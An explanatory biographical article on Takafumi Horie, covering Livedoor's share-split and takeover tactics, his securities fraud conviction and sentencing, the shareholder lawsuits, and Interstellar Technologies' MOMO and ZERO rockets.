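# Takafumi Horie (Horiemon): Livedoor founder, rocket entrepreneur and technology commentator

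## From the University of Tokyo to the Fuji Television bid, 1991 to 2005

Takafumi Horie (born 1972) is a Japanese entrepreneur, author and media commentator who founded the internet company Livedoor and later a rocket company, Interstellar Technologies. Many Japanese know him as Horiemon, a nickname that plays on his supposed likeness to Doraemon, the cartoon robot cat. In 2004 and 2005 he tried to buy a baseball team and a radio company that held a large stake in Fuji Television, and he ran for parliament. Prosecutors raided Livedoor in January 2006, and a court later convicted him of securities fraud. Looking back on the years before the raid, some still see him as an outsider who was punished for challenging closed institutions, while others see a financier whose company had little substance beyond its share price.

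### A web shop goes public

Horie grew up in Fukuoka Prefecture and entered the humanities course of the University of Tokyo in 1991. He started an informal web business with friends and classmates in 1995, which is why some sources give that year for the founding. The company itself, Livin' on the Edge, dates from April 1996, according to The Japan Times' *Major events related to Livedoor* (2006). Horie was still a student then, and later left without a degree. The parent of a pupil at the cram school where he worked provided the starting capital of ¥6 million, according to *livedoor*, a company history drawn from securities filings and business magazines. The firm had no product of its own that would have made its name known to the public, and instead built and ran websites for clients such as Fuji Photo Film and Bandai.

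The company's share price rose well before its sales did. In August 1999 it issued shares at ¥50,000 each, and a month later two outside investors paid ¥3 million a share. In April 2000 it listed on Mothers, the Tokyo Stock Exchange's market for startups, at a price equivalent to ¥72 million for one of the August shares, 1,440 times their issue price eight months earlier. The listing raised about ¥6 billion just before the dot-com collapse, while revenue for the seven months to September 1999 had been about ¥200 million. Ryoji Miyauchi, the finance chief and a tax accountant who had once had the company as a client, led the listing. Within six days of the listing, the company had set up an investment vehicle.

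In November 2002 Horie's company took over the business of Livedoor, a bankrupt free internet provider with about 1.5 million subscribers and a far better-known brand. The company renamed itself Edge in April 2003 and Livedoor in February 2004. The provider's customers drifted away to Yahoo. Horie responded by copying Yahoo's services, arguing that Yahoo had itself grown by copying, but according to *livedoor* the user base did not grow.

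### Stock splits and share swaps

Livedoor increased its number of shares through stock splits. A split divides each share into several and by itself leaves the company's total value unchanged. Livedoor split its stock 10-for-1 in August 2003, 100-for-1 in February 2004 and 10-for-1 again that August, so one share from before the first split became 10,000. The company wanted shares that individual investors could afford, The Japan Times reported in *696 yen last week Livedoor plummets under 100 yen a share* (2006). Horie also argued that more shareholders meant more users and more people to spread the word. Executives approved the 100-for-1 split in thirty minutes over a mobile phone, after one of them proposed it to beat a rival's 21-for-1 split.

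A share split changes nothing in itself, but it could move the price in Japan because the new shares were issued late, as Yokoyama (2005) explained in *株式分割の効力発生前倒し* for the Daiwa Institute of Research. Trading moved to the lower, post-split price at once, but the new share certificates arrived only about 50 days after the date that fixed who would receive them. Until then, only the old shares circulated normally.

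A company with 1 million shares at ¥100,000 each is worth ¥100 billion. If it splits each share into 100, it has, on paper, 100 million shares at ¥1,000 and is still worth ¥100 billion. For about seven weeks, though, holders can readily sell only the 1 million old shares, 1% of the total. If eager buyers then push the price to ¥1,500, the company's market value rises to ¥150 billion, although nothing about the business has changed.

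Now suppose that company buys another firm for ¥3 billion through a share swap, paying the owners in its own shares at the market price. It must issue 3 million shares if the price is ¥1,000, but only 2 million if it is ¥1,500. If the price falls back to ¥1,000 after a purchase at ¥1,500, the sellers hold ¥2 billion of stock for a business they sold for ¥3 billion, and the buyer's existing shareholders have kept the difference.

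Real prices roughly followed this pattern. Yokoyama charted an unnamed "Company X" whose shares rose from about ¥3,000 to over ¥18,000 in a month after a 100-for-1 split, then fell almost back to their starting price by the time the new shares arrived around 20 February. Company X had also done a share swap in that period. The dates fit Livedoor's split. *livedoor* records that the stock rose by the daily maximum for fifteen straight days in January 2004, taking the company's market value past ¥800 billion.

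Across the market, the effect was smaller and less clear-cut. *Trading Restrictions and Stock Prices* (Greenwood, 2009) found returns of over 30% around the most restrictive Japanese splits, most of which reversed once investors could sell again. *The Japan Stock Split Bubble and Livedoor shock* (Kohsaka, 2012) found that the average splitting company's shares were still about 18% above their starting price after the new shares were delivered, so the shortage of shares cannot explain the whole rise. Investors also seem to have treated a split as good news.

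As Yokoyama noted, none of this was illegal in itself, but it made the market look murky. In March 2005 the exchange asked companies not to split their shares by more than 5-for-1, and for splits from January 2006 it removed most of the delay in delivering the new shares.

### The baseball bid

Horie was little known outside the stock market until 30 June 2004, when Livedoor announced that it wanted to buy the Kintetsu Buffaloes, a debt-laden baseball team in Osaka. Livedoor set aside ¥1 billion to ¥3 billion, and Horie promised to keep the team independent and professional baseball at 12 teams. The team's owner, the railway company Kintetsu, had already refused, according to The Japan Times' *Livedoor tries for debt laden Buffaloes offer turned down* (2004). Kintetsu preferred to merge the team with another club, Orix BlueWave.

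The Japan Times' *Livedoor boss may create new team if Buffaloes bid fails* (2004) reported that in August Horie told members of the Osaka prefectural assembly that newcomers found it very hard to enter baseball and that Livedoor might start a team from scratch. According to the Taipei Times (2004), the owners approved the merger on 8 September, which cut the Pacific League from six teams to five and led to the first players' strike in the history of Japanese baseball. Livedoor then applied to create a new club in the northern city of Sendai, as did Rakuten, a larger internet company that ran an online shopping mall.

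Officials chose Rakuten on 2 November. Rakuten's was the first new professional team since 1954, not counting mergers and acquisitions, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Rakuten gets new baseball team* (2004). Horie lost, but Livedoor gained national publicity and the league returned to six teams, which he had campaigned for and the owners had voted against.

### The bid for Nippon Broadcasting

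The next target was Nippon Broadcasting System (NBS), a radio company that owned 22.5% of the much bigger Fuji Television, which had begun as its subsidiary. According to *Fighting off Livedoor and taking Nippon Broadcasting fully in-house (2005)*, a buyer could therefore gain a hold over Fuji Television, worth ¥600 billion, through NBS, worth ¥200 billion. The investor Yoshiaki Murakami had noticed this earlier and built up a large stake in NBS. On 17 January 2005 Fuji Television tried to remove this weakness with a tender offer (a public invitation to all shareholders to sell at a stated price) of ¥5,950 per NBS share.

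Livedoor got in first, buying 29.6% of NBS early on 8 February through the exchange's off-hours trading system. The purchase included shares from Murakami's fund and brought Livedoor's total stake to 35%. The legal scholar Kanda pointed out in *New Era of Hostile Takeovers* that a hostile bidder would normally have made its own tender offer. Horie said the aim was to link Fuji's media businesses to the internet. Fuji Television's board rejected the idea the next day.

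According to *M&A発表が買収者側の株式市場に与える影響* (Adachi, 2005), a Kyoto University study, Livedoor needed roughly ¥100 billion and raised ¥80 billion of it by issuing an unusual bond to the American investment bank Lehman Brothers. Livedoor's reported net profit was then under ¥4 billion a year. The bond paid no interest, but Lehman could convert it into new Livedoor shares at 90% of the recent market price. The two sides recalculated this conversion price every week, with a floor of ¥157, so Lehman received more shares if the market price fell. Horie also lent Lehman over 46 million shares, which it began to sell two days after the announcement.

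By 15 April Lehman had converted the whole bond into about 269 million new shares. Livedoor's share count had risen by 41% and its share price had fallen by 27%. Estimates of Lehman's profit range from ¥16 billion to ¥22 billion. Livedoor's other shareholders bore that cost, and Adachi thought the company should have worked out more carefully what it was giving away.

To resist Livedoor, the NBS board decided on 23 February to give Fuji Television rights to 47.2 million new shares, equal to 144% of existing shares. Exercising them would have cut Livedoor's holding from 42% to 17%. NBS argued that control by Livedoor was incompatible with its public role as a broadcaster, and said it would spend the proceeds on a studio project.

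Livedoor went to court and won three times in March, twice in the Tokyo District Court and then in the Tokyo High Court. The reasoning was that shareholders appoint directors, so directors may not issue shares mainly in order to choose their own shareholders. The High Court left room for exceptions, which Takahashi and Sakamoto, in *Japanese Corporate Law*, list. A board might defend itself against a bidder who

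- wants only to sell the shares back at a high price ("greenmail");
- means to strip out know-how, key customers and the like;
- plans to use the target's assets to secure or repay its own debts;
- seeks temporary control in order to sell off property and pay itself large dividends.

The target company has to produce the evidence, and NBS had not done so.

By 25 March Livedoor had a majority of the votes in NBS, but it never used them. NBS lent its Fuji Television shares to two financial firms, which made them harder for Livedoor to obtain, and the parties settled on 18 April. Fuji Television bought Livedoor's half of NBS for about ¥103 billion and paid another ¥44 billion for new shares amounting to 12.75% of Livedoor. The companies had not yet fully agreed on the business alliance, the stated purpose of the bid, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Fuji, Livedoor agree to bury hatchet*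 (2005). WARC (2005) quoted Horie as saying, "I'm sorry to have caused a stir over the past two months," and reported that combining broadcasting and the internet had been his goal for ten years.

*The off-hours raid on Nippon Broadcasting* argues that Livedoor ended up buying cash rather than control, and may have measured success that way from the start. The figures partly support this. Livedoor spent about ¥100 billion and received ¥103 billion for its NBS shares, so it roughly broke even on them. Nearly all the rest of the ¥147 billion was payment for new Livedoor stock, which is fundraising rather than profit. The price also does not look much like greenmail, since Fuji paid ¥6,300 for each NBS share that Livedoor held directly, about 6% more than its own tender offer.

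### The 2005 election

That summer Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi called a snap election, and on 19 August Horie announced that he would run in Hiroshima's sixth district against the sitting member, Shizuka Kamei, a rebel from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. Horie considered standing for the party but ran as an independent with its leadership's support, and Koizumi praised him as a face of the new Japan. Horie lost by 84,433 votes to 110,979, a respectable result for a first-time candidate. The campaign tied him to Koizumi's liberalising programme, and that association embarrassed the government five months later. Horie returned to business and that autumn announced a first plan for crewed spaceflight.

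### Challenger or dealmaker

The case for Horie as a challenger rests mostly on the NBS takeover fight. Hostile bids were rare in Japan before 2005, and respectable opinion condemned them. *Contesting “Corporate Value” Through Takeover Bids in Japan* (Whittaker and Hayakawa, 2007) describes how boards usually defended themselves by issuing new shares to a friendly company, which courts generally allowed if there was even a small need for capital. The NBS studio project might have met that test. But Livedoor got the courts to apply a stricter rule, from a 1989 case, to a famous media group in a highly public dispute.

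Company boards took notice of the bid. The Japan Times' *Deciding on the best defense* (2005) noted that even Toyota, far too large to be a likely target, had reportedly looked at takeover defences, and in May 2005 the government issued its first guidelines on them. Whittaker and Hayakawa call the bid a watershed and think the change outlasted Horie's fall. They also quote a *Financial Times* editorial, published two days after the raid, which said Japan needed "more, not fewer, aggressive mould-breakers like Horie". This argument does not depend on Horie's motives, because if directors should not pick their own shareholders, that applies to any bidder.

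The opposing case starts from Livedoor's accounts. In the year to September 2005, the group reported an operating profit of ¥12.7 billion. Its finance division earned ¥14.6 billion, more than the group's total, while the web portal that gave the company its name made ¥0.3 billion. The sources of the finance profits included selling a subsidiary's shares and underwriting the same type of bond that Lehman had taken, and *livedoor* concludes that every line depended on share prices staying high. Livedoor had sold new stock in April 2004 at nearly 200 times forecast earnings, when about 15 was normal for a listed company. A Livedoor executive later said that without that money the company could have failed at any time.

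Kawakita (2009), in *ライブドアの情報と株価*, estimated Livedoor's value from its accounts for the year to September 2004, with the false entries removed. Assuming sales growth of 5% a year and a 10% margin, the estimate was ¥31.4 billion, or about ¥52 a share, compared with the ¥329 a share Fuji Television paid. Milder assumptions about risk raised the estimate to ¥45.5 billion. Both estimates were below the ¥53.6 billion of shareholders' capital on Livedoor's own books.

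The comparison is a little unfair because the estimate covers only the period before Lehman's ¥80 billion arrived. Adding that sum and dividing by the larger number of shares gives about ¥120, which still leaves much of the gap. Anyone who believed in Livedoor had to expect Horie to find a very profitable use for the cash.

Miyauchi, the finance chief, more or less conceded the point. In an interview eleven days before the arrests, he said "the smaller the float the more easily the price rises", the float being the shares available to trade. He also likened the method to slash-and-burn farming, according to *The hundred-for-one split, and booking share gains as operating profit (2004)*, and hoped to give it up, because with a single-A credit rating Livedoor could borrow at just over 1% and would not have to do anything reckless.

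## The Livedoor case: what the courts found and what Horie disputes

Four days after Miyauchi gave that interview, on the evening of 16 January 2006, prosecutors searched Livedoor's offices and Horie's home. Livedoor shares had closed that day at ¥696. They then fell by the daily maximum for six trading days in a row, to ¥176, according to a March 2012 civil judgment of the Supreme Court of Japan. On 18 January, sell orders brought the Tokyo Stock Exchange's computers close to their limit, and the exchange stopped all trading 20 minutes early. The Nikkei average lost more than 400 points that day, according to McNamara's law-journal article *The Livedoor Shock* (2009).

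Prosecutors arrested Horie on 23 January. Livedoor dismissed him the next day, and the exchange delisted the company on 14 April. Kageyama (2007), in *Japan's fallen dot-com star gets 2 1/2-year term*, reported that Horie spent three months in detention and, unlike most suspects in Japan, did not sign a confession.

While Horie was there in February, the opposition politician Hisayasu Nagata told parliament that Horie had ordered a ¥30 million payment to the son of the ruling party's secretary-general. Nagata's evidence was an email, which proved to be a fake, and he gave up his seat. The charges against Horie concerned two other matters, both from the second half of 2004.

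### The Money Life announcements

Livedoor Marketing, earlier called ValueClick Japan, was a Livedoor subsidiary with its own stock market listing. On 25 October 2004 it announced that it would take over Money Life, a Tokyo publisher, through a share swap. But the Livedoor group had bought Money Life four months earlier and held it through an investment partnership (a pooled fund) that Livedoor controlled. The subsidiary was therefore issuing new shares to a fund within the group in return for a business the group already owned.

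The terms were also false. The subsidiary offered one of its own shares for each Money Life share, which valued the publisher at ¥400 million, but the Supreme Court put the publisher's real value at ¥100 million. The fund stood to receive about four times as many new shares as an honest valuation would have given it, and it could sell them to the public. Outside investors thought an independent seller had agreed to the price.

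The subsidiary also published inflated results in November. On 13 February 2006, prosecutors charged Horie and three other executives over both announcements, which they said were meant to raise the subsidiary's share price, according to The Japan Times' *Horie charged for violating securities law*.

### How a loss became a profit

The larger charge concerned Livedoor's own group accounts for the year to September 2004, which it filed that December. They showed an ordinary profit of ¥5.03 billion. (Ordinary profit is a Japanese measure that includes interest and similar items but leaves out one-off gains and tax.) The Supreme Court's figures show how Livedoor got there:

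| Item | ¥ million |
|---|---|
| Actual ordinary result | −313 |
| Gains on Livedoor's own shares, booked as sales | +3,767 |
| Fictitious sales to one company | +700 |
| Fictitious sales to a second company | +880 |
| Reported ordinary profit | 5,034 |

Livedoor booked ¥1.58 billion in fictitious sales to two companies it was taking over. Prosecutors told reporters that Livedoor had shifted the companies' deposits onto its own books.

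The gains on Livedoor's own shares matter because accountants record money a company raises by selling its own stock as capital, meaning money that shareholders have put in, rather than as revenue. If a company sells ten new shares for ¥1,000 each, it has ¥10,000 more in the bank, but no customer has bought anything, and the existing owners hold a smaller part of the company. If it buys back shares at ¥600 and resells them at ¥1,000, the extra ¥400 per share is also capital because it comes from a shareholder. If this money counted as revenue, a company could report almost any profit it liked by selling stock, and the higher profit would help it sell the next batch at a better price.

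Livedoor used investment partnerships as intermediaries. They sold Livedoor shares on the market, and the group booked the gains as sales. An investor earns real income when an independent fund makes money on shares and pays the investor part of it. But if the fund is only the company under another name, the company has sold its own shares and earned no income. The legality of ¥3.77 billion of the reported profit depended on whether Livedoor's funds were independent.

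### Whether the accounts were false

Horie's trial opened in September 2006, and he pleaded not guilty. On 16 March 2007 the Tokyo District Court convicted him and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Kageyama quoted the chief judge, Toshiyuki Kosaka, as saying that the funds were "established for the purpose of evading the law". Two days later Horie told a television programme that "there was no false accounting" and that he had not meant to pad earnings, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Convicted Japanese Dotcom Tycoon Defiant* (2007).

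Horie had some support for his view of the rules. Experts told Kageyama that Japan still lacked clear laws for companies as acquisitive as Livedoor. Keith Henry, a consultant interviewed for Reuters' *Japanese Internet entrepreneur Takafumi Horie sentenced to two years and six months* (2007), thought Horie had been caught in Japan's move from case-by-case decisions among insiders to written rules.

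That argument has merit for the funds, but it accounts for only part of the overstated profit. Even if the court had accepted all the share gains as revenue, Livedoor's ordinary profit would have been about ¥3.45 billion, not the ¥5.03 billion it reported. Unclear rules on investment partnerships cannot excuse recording sales that never happened, and they are irrelevant to telling the market that Money Life was worth four times its real value. On those points, Horie needed to show that he did not know the sales and the valuation were false.

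### What Horie knew

Four Livedoor executives admitted guilt and testified for the prosecution, according to Asiajin's *30 Months in Prison for Livedoor Founder Horiemon*. On appeal, Horie argued that he had not intended to falsify anything. Prosecutors answered that nobody at Livedoor could have committed the crimes without his instructions or consent, WARC reported. The defence had a reasonable point about the witnesses, because Japanese courts tend to be lenient with defendants who confess. The defence also accused prosecutors of ignoring thefts from Livedoor by Miyauchi and others.

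News reports of the verdict described Horie as the scheme's author. Kageyama wrote that, according to the judge, he "masterminded" the network of funds. The court's own summary gave him a smaller role. *ライブドア事件の「忘れ物」* (Fujishima 2007), a commentary for the Daiwa Institute of Research, quotes the court as finding that for most of the charges Horie had only approved proposals from Miyauchi and others, and that the evidence did not show he had led each crime. The Supreme Court later wrote similarly that Livedoor filed the accounts on his "instruction or approval".

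Fujishima's direct quotation is better evidence than a reporter's same-day paraphrase, and it shows that the courts convicted Horie for giving his approval as president. That was enough to make him guilty, but it makes the length of his sentence harder to explain.

### Whether prosecutors singled him out

Horie has always said that prosecutors went after him because he stood out. His lawyer, Yasuyuki Takai, told the trial court that they had "forcibly scripted a story", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Horie made the argument at length in *Tettei Kosen* ("Complete Resistance"), a book he published in 2009 during his appeals. In April 2011 he accused prosecutors of inventing the scandal to discourage risky new ventures, according to *Japan Livedoor tycoon Horie to be jailed* (2011). The verdicts do little to settle this, because a criminal court decides whether a defendant broke the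 law, not why prosecutors chose that defendant.

Horie's best example of unequal treatment was Nikko Cordial, then Japan's third-biggest securities company, which had its own accounting scandal while he was on trial. The financial regulator fined Nikko ¥500 million, and the exchange decided days before Horie's verdict to let it keep its listing. The Japan Times' *After Horie's fall Nikko case seen smacking of favoritism* (2007) quoted the economist Koetsu Aizawa on the unfairness of "slamming the little guy who stands out while letting big names go".

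But prosecutors had not generally let big names go. The Financial Services Agency's *告発事件の概要一覧表* (2026), an official list of securities cases that regulators referred to prosecutors, includes false-accounting cases against

- Yamaichi Securities, in 1998;
- the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan and Nippon Credit Bank, in 1999;
- Seibu Railway, in March 2005;
- the cosmetics and textile group Kanebo, in August 2005, five months before the Livedoor raid.

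All of these were older and more respectable than Livedoor. The bank executives won acquittals, but only after nine years in one case and twelve in the other. Their cases concerned how much a bank should have set aside for bad loans, a question that leaves more room for honest disagreement than a fictitious sale does.

The Nikko comparison shows that regulators were inconsistent, and Livedoor's shareholders in particular had reason to complain about the delisting, but it is not evidence that the charges against Horie were invented or that only outsiders faced such charges.

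### Whether prison was proportionate

Prosecutors had asked for four years, and the maximum was five, according to Pinsent Masons. However, executives in such cases usually received suspended sentences, which they would serve only if they offended again. The Tokyo High Court rejected Horie's appeal on 25 July 2008, along with his claim that the penalty was unjustly heavy, and described him as "lacking dignity", according to The Japan Times' *Horie's 30 month prison term upheld* (2008).

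The official list covers 13 companies that regulators reported for false annual accounts between May 1994 and March 2005. At five of them, at least one executive ultimately received an unsuspended prison term. All five were among the seven companies added from June 2002 onward. A prison sentence like Horie's was therefore the less common outcome over the whole period, but had become normal by the time of the Livedoor raid.

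Some of the sentences were even the same length as Horie's:

| Defendant | False accounts | Sentence | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman of Yamaichi Securities | Hid losses in shell companies | 2½ years | Yes |
| Executive in the Seibu Railway case | Understated a parent company's shareholding | 2½ years, plus a fine | Yes |
| Chairman of Nanaboshi | Booked fictitious construction work | 2½ years | No |
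| Horie | Booked own-share gains and fictitious sales | 2½ years | No |

The Seibu sentence also covered insider trading, and Horie's covered the Money Life announcements. The comparison is also rough because some of the executives who went to prison had done more than falsify accounts. The president of Media Links, a technology company, received three and a half years in prison. A judgment published by Courts of Japan, with the same sentence and fines, also covers the embezzlement of about ¥247 million.

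Even so, the table supports a better argument than the one Horie usually makes. The heads of old, large companies were prosecuted like everyone else, but they tended to stay out of prison.

As Fujishima reads the District Court's summary, the court gave three reasons for the heavy sentence: Horie was responsible as the manager who let the crimes happen, he showed no remorse towards investors who had lost money, and he gained personally by selling his own shares at high prices. The personal gain does distinguish him from an executive who hides losses to keep a firm alive. The point about remorse is more troubling. Horie refused to apologise on television because an apology "would be inconsistent with my assertions", and he said that he had taken enough responsibility by losing his company, his salary and his liberty. A defendant who believes he is innocent cannot show remorse without lying,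 so part of the sentence was in effect a penalty for contesting the case.

Horie's defenders also argued that a start-up could fight big companies only by using guerrilla tactics at the edge of the law. Fujishima replied that Livedoor was a big company by then, with annual sales of ¥78 billion and assets of ¥330 billion. Yet its board, he said, consisted of its own business heads, and it had only two outside auditors, the legal minimum.

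The Supreme Court dismissed Horie's appeal on 25 April 2011 and his final objection on 20 May, according to The Japan Times' *Horie's jail sentence finalized* (2011). A lower court had already given him credit for 40 days in detention. He entered prison in June. He promised to "use the rest of my life to state my case". He was paroled in March 2013, after 21 months.

### Murakami's conviction

The bid for Nippon Broadcasting led to a separate criminal case. Yoshiaki Murakami, a fund manager who had built a stake in the radio company before Livedoor did, learned from Horie that Livedoor planned to buy a large block of Nippon Broadcasting shares. He traded on that knowledge and made about ¥3 billion, according to The Japan Times' *Inside trader's appeal rejected* (2011).

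Japanese law forbids such trading once the buyer has made a "decision" to buy. A company may discuss a purchase long before it has the money, so the courts had to determine when discussion becomes a decision. The Tokyo High Court required a well-founded prospect that the purchase could succeed. On 6 June 2011 the Supreme Court called that test wrong, as Miyamoto (2011) explains in *村上ファンド事件最高裁決定*. The Court held that a company has made a decision once the people who run it resolve to work on the purchase as company business and intend to carry it out.

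Murakami lost under either test. He received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years, so he stayed free in the month Horie went to prison. He also had to pay a ¥3 million fine and a surcharge of about ¥1.15 billion.

### Who caused the crash

Thousands of shareholders sued, and their cases raised the question of whether the false accounts or the raid had caused the share price to collapse. The answer also matters for Horie's reputation.

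Under a 2004 law, investors who bought shares in the year before false accounts were disclosed, and still held them at the time of disclosure, do not have to prove their loss in detail. The court presumes that the loss per share is the average price in the month before the disclosure minus the average in the month after. For Livedoor these averages were ¥720 and ¥135, so the presumed loss was ¥585 a share. The company can reduce that amount by showing that something other than the false accounts caused part of the fall.

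The lower courts disagreed widely about how much to deduct from the damages, according to Fukuda and Yoshikawa (2012) in *ライブドア事件最高裁判決*. In a suit by 3,340 shareholders, the District Court held that the law covered only the extra amount buyers had paid because of the false accounts. It attributed about two-thirds of the fall in the share price to the raid, the arrests, the news coverage and similar events, and awarded ¥200 a share. The award rose to ¥550 on appeal. Six institutional investors received about ¥410 a share at first and about ¥527 on appeal.

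The Supreme Court upheld the ¥527 in March 2012. It reasoned that anyone who commits such a serious crime should expect a raid, the president's dismissal, a delisting and panic selling, so the company must pay for those losses too. It allowed only a 10% deduction, for news about the Money Life deal, a separate deception. Justice Kiyoko Okabe dissented, arguing that the crash after the disclosure came from damage to Livedoor's own standing and hurt every shareholder alike. Matsuo (2012), in *ライブドア事件*, found merit in this, because a company that compensates some of its shareholders for a loss they all share is taking the money from the others.

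McNamara raised a different doubt, noting that Livedoor's later reports had correct figures, although the company never told investors it had made a correction. The six institutions bought their shares between May 2005 and January 2006, so the most recent accounts available to them were accurate. The District Court answered this kind of objection by reasoning that investors, whether or not they read the company's reports, rely on the market price, which reflects everything the company has published.

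The Supreme Court also ruled against Horie on the crash. The ruling concerns legal responsibility and does not rule out the view that a quieter investigation would have cost investors less.

The first judgments alone awarded about ¥18.6 billion: ¥9.54 billion to the six institutions, ¥7.6 billion to the 3,340 shareholders, who had asked for ¥23 billion, and ¥1.46 billion to another group of 410. The Japan Times (2009) and a second report in the paper recorded the last two awards. Fuji Television, which had paid ¥44 billion for its Livedoor shares, sued for ¥35 billion. Livedoor sued its former executives. Horie settled for about ¥21 billion, and six others paid about ¥760 million between them.

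### New rules and new owners

Parliament passed a new securities law in June 2006. Its internal control rules, known as J-SOX after the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, require listed companies to assess and report on the systems that keep their accounts reliable. The rules apply to financial years from April 2008, according to Mondaq's *Trends in securities litigation in Japan*. Livedoor was only one cause of the law, since the government had begun tightening securities law in 2005, after the Seibu and Kanebo cases.

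J-SOX might not have stopped Livedoor. Internal controls work best against employees who deceive their managers, but at Livedoor the finance chief proposed the deals and the president approved them. Fujishima similarly complained that the limits on stock splits and the stricter takeover rules treated symptoms, when companies needed boards able to say no.

Livedoor's web business continued after the scandal. The old company became a holding company, sold the business to the South Korean internet group NHN in 2010 for a reported ¥6.3 billion, and finished winding up in December 2012. NHN's Japanese arm, later Line Corporation, ran the portal and blogs for a decade. In 2022 Minkabu, a Japanese financial information company, took over the business, and Horie returned to Livedoor as an executive adviser.

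## Interstellar Technologies: the rockets and Horie's part in them

Horie took up two space projects in 2005, while he was still running Livedoor. One was a crewed spacecraft based on a Russian design, which he said would fly within five years but which never flew. The other, a small uncrewed rocket, grew into Interstellar Technologies (IST), a company in Taiki, a town of just under 6,000 people on the coast of Hokkaido.

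### Founder, funder and publicist

Sources give different starting dates for Interstellar Technologies (IST). A group of amateurs called Natsu no Rocket Dan ("Summer Rocket Group") had been active since 1997. Horie began sponsoring the rocket work in 2005, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Takafumi Horie*, and some sources count the company from that year. In slides shown to a government committee in 2020, IST dated the business from 2006, the year Horie joined the amateurs. The present company dates from January 2013, when Horie was in prison, two months before his parole.

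Horie did not start the group, but he paid for its work when few others would have, and he recruited the engineer who went on to lead it. *Horie's "World's Lowest-Performance Rocket"* (Horie, Inagawa and Sasagawa, 2017), an interview for the advertising agency Dentsu, describes the recruitment. In 2013 Takahiro Inagawa, a graduate student in mechanical engineering, was about to join a large manufacturer when he came to help with a launch as an intern. On the last day Horie talked him into joining IST instead, and Inagawa became president the next year.

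Since then the two have split the work. According to Interstellar Technologies slides, Inagawa is in charge of rocket development, and Horie, a director since 2017, is in charge of fundraising and sales. Horie also brings publicity, partly through his YouTube channel and books.

Interstellar Technologies listed Horie as a director in June 2024, and the business directory StartupIntros still did in 2026. He does not run the company. Satoshi Nakayama, who had spent 12 years developing rocket and satellite equipment at Mitsubishi Precision, became president on 1 February 2026, and Inagawa stayed on as chief executive, according to the company's *Interstellar appoints Satoshi Nakayama as Representative Director and President*. It is unclear how much of the company Horie still owns. It has raised most of its private money by issuing new shares, which tends to shrink a founder's stake.

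### The Super Cub of rockets

In the 2017 interview, Horie compared a conventional rocket to a Ferrari and IST's to a Honda Super Cub, a small, cheap motorcycle that also gets its rider to the destination. Inagawa argued that engineers had brought rockets close to their theoretical best in the 1960s and that the last few percentage points hardly mattered. IST would give up performance to save money, using ordinary commercial parts wherever it could, discarding each rocket after one flight, and building many of them. Inagawa expected mass production to cut the price of a satellite launcher from hundreds of millions of yen to tens of millions.

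IST's first rocket, MOMO, was a low performer compared with the research rockets of Japan's space agency, JAXA. According to IST's 2020 slides, MOMO weighs 1,100 kg and climbs to between 100 and 120 km, while JAXA's S-310 weighs 700 kg and climbs to about 200 km. The lower performance made sense only because MOMO was cheap, at about ¥50 million a launch.

Horie also dismissed reusable rockets, arguing that recovery and maintenance use up most of the savings. That no longer looks right as a general rule, since SpaceX has reflown its Falcon 9 boosters hundreds of times, but it may still hold for a small company with few launches. But mass production, like reuse, saves money only for a company that launches often.

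### Seven flights of MOMO

MOMO is a sounding rocket, which rises into space and falls back without entering orbit. It is about 10 metres long and half a metre wide, and burns ethanol with liquid oxygen. The engine runs for 100 seconds, then the rocket coasts, giving up to 20 kg of instruments about four minutes of near-weightlessness.

The public helped to pay for the first launch, contributing ¥22.7 million towards a target of ¥27 million. Somebody bought the top reward, the right to press the launch button, for ¥10 million. Horie said the offer "started as half a joke".

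| Date | Rocket | Peak altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2017 | MOMO-1 | 20 km | Controllers lost contact after 66 seconds, which triggered an engine shutdown |
| 30 June 2018 | MOMO-2 | Almost none | Fell back onto the pad four seconds after lift-off and exploded |
| 4 May 2019 | MOMO-3 | 113.4 km | Success |
| 27 July 2019 | MOMO-4 | 13 km | Onboard computer detected a problem and stopped the engine early |
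| 14 June 2020 | MOMO-5 | 11.5 km | Sparks appeared near the engine nozzle and controllers aborted the flight |
| 3 July 2021 | MOMO-7 | 99 km | Success |
| 31 July 2021 | MOMO-6 | 92.3 km | Success |

With MOMO-3, IST became the first private Japanese company to reach space, as stated in JAXA's industry directory, *Interstellar Technologies Inc*. People often credit IST with reaching space three times, which is true by the American threshold of about 80 km, but only MOMO-3 reached the usual international boundary of 100 km.

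The 2021 flights also suggest that IST's redesign made its rocket more reliable. After trouble with the nozzle on MOMO-5 and with the igniter on the next launch attempt, the company spent about a year on the redesign, and the new version then worked twice in four weeks. Two flights are a small sample, but the old version had succeeded once in five tries, and the engineers had replaced the parts that were failing.

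### Why orbit is so much harder

A rocket that goes straight up to 100 km falls back down, because gravity there is only about 3% weaker than on the ground. A satellite stays up by moving sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. At 550 km, the altitude for which IST is designing its next rocket, that takes about 7.6 km per second. Coasting up to 100 km takes only about 1.4 km per second, ignoring air resistance. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, each kilogram needs about 29 times as much of it at orbital speed.

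The effect on the rocket's design is severe. The speed a rocket can gain is

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at the start and m₁ its mass once the propellant has gone. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3 km per second. To gain 1.4 km per second, propellant must make up 37% of the starting mass. To gain 7.6, it must make up 92%, so the tanks, engines, electronics and satellite have to fit into the remaining 8%. Gravity and air resistance during the climb make the real margin thinner still. Orbital rockets therefore drop their empty lower stages on the way up, and each extra stage brings another engine that must start in flight and another separation that can fail.

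The Super Cub idea is harder to apply to an orbital rocket than to a sounding rocket. A sounding rocket can carry heavy, ordinary parts and still reach its target, but for each extra kilogram in an orbital rocket's final stage, the satellite must be a kilogram lighter. Inagawa knew this in 2017, and called the sounding rocket "merely a milestone".

### ZERO

IST's orbital rocket, ZERO, has two stages, stands 32 metres tall and weighs 71 tonnes, according to the company's 2024 slides. It is about 65 times as heavy as MOMO. The first stage has nine engines that burn liquid methane made from cattle manure, which is plentiful around Taiki, according to Space Bandits' startup directory entry *Interstellar Technologies*. JAXA's directory lists a payload of up to 1,000 kg to low orbit. The launch tracker Space Launch Now lists 250 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path commonly used for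 observation satellites because it takes them over each place at the same local time.

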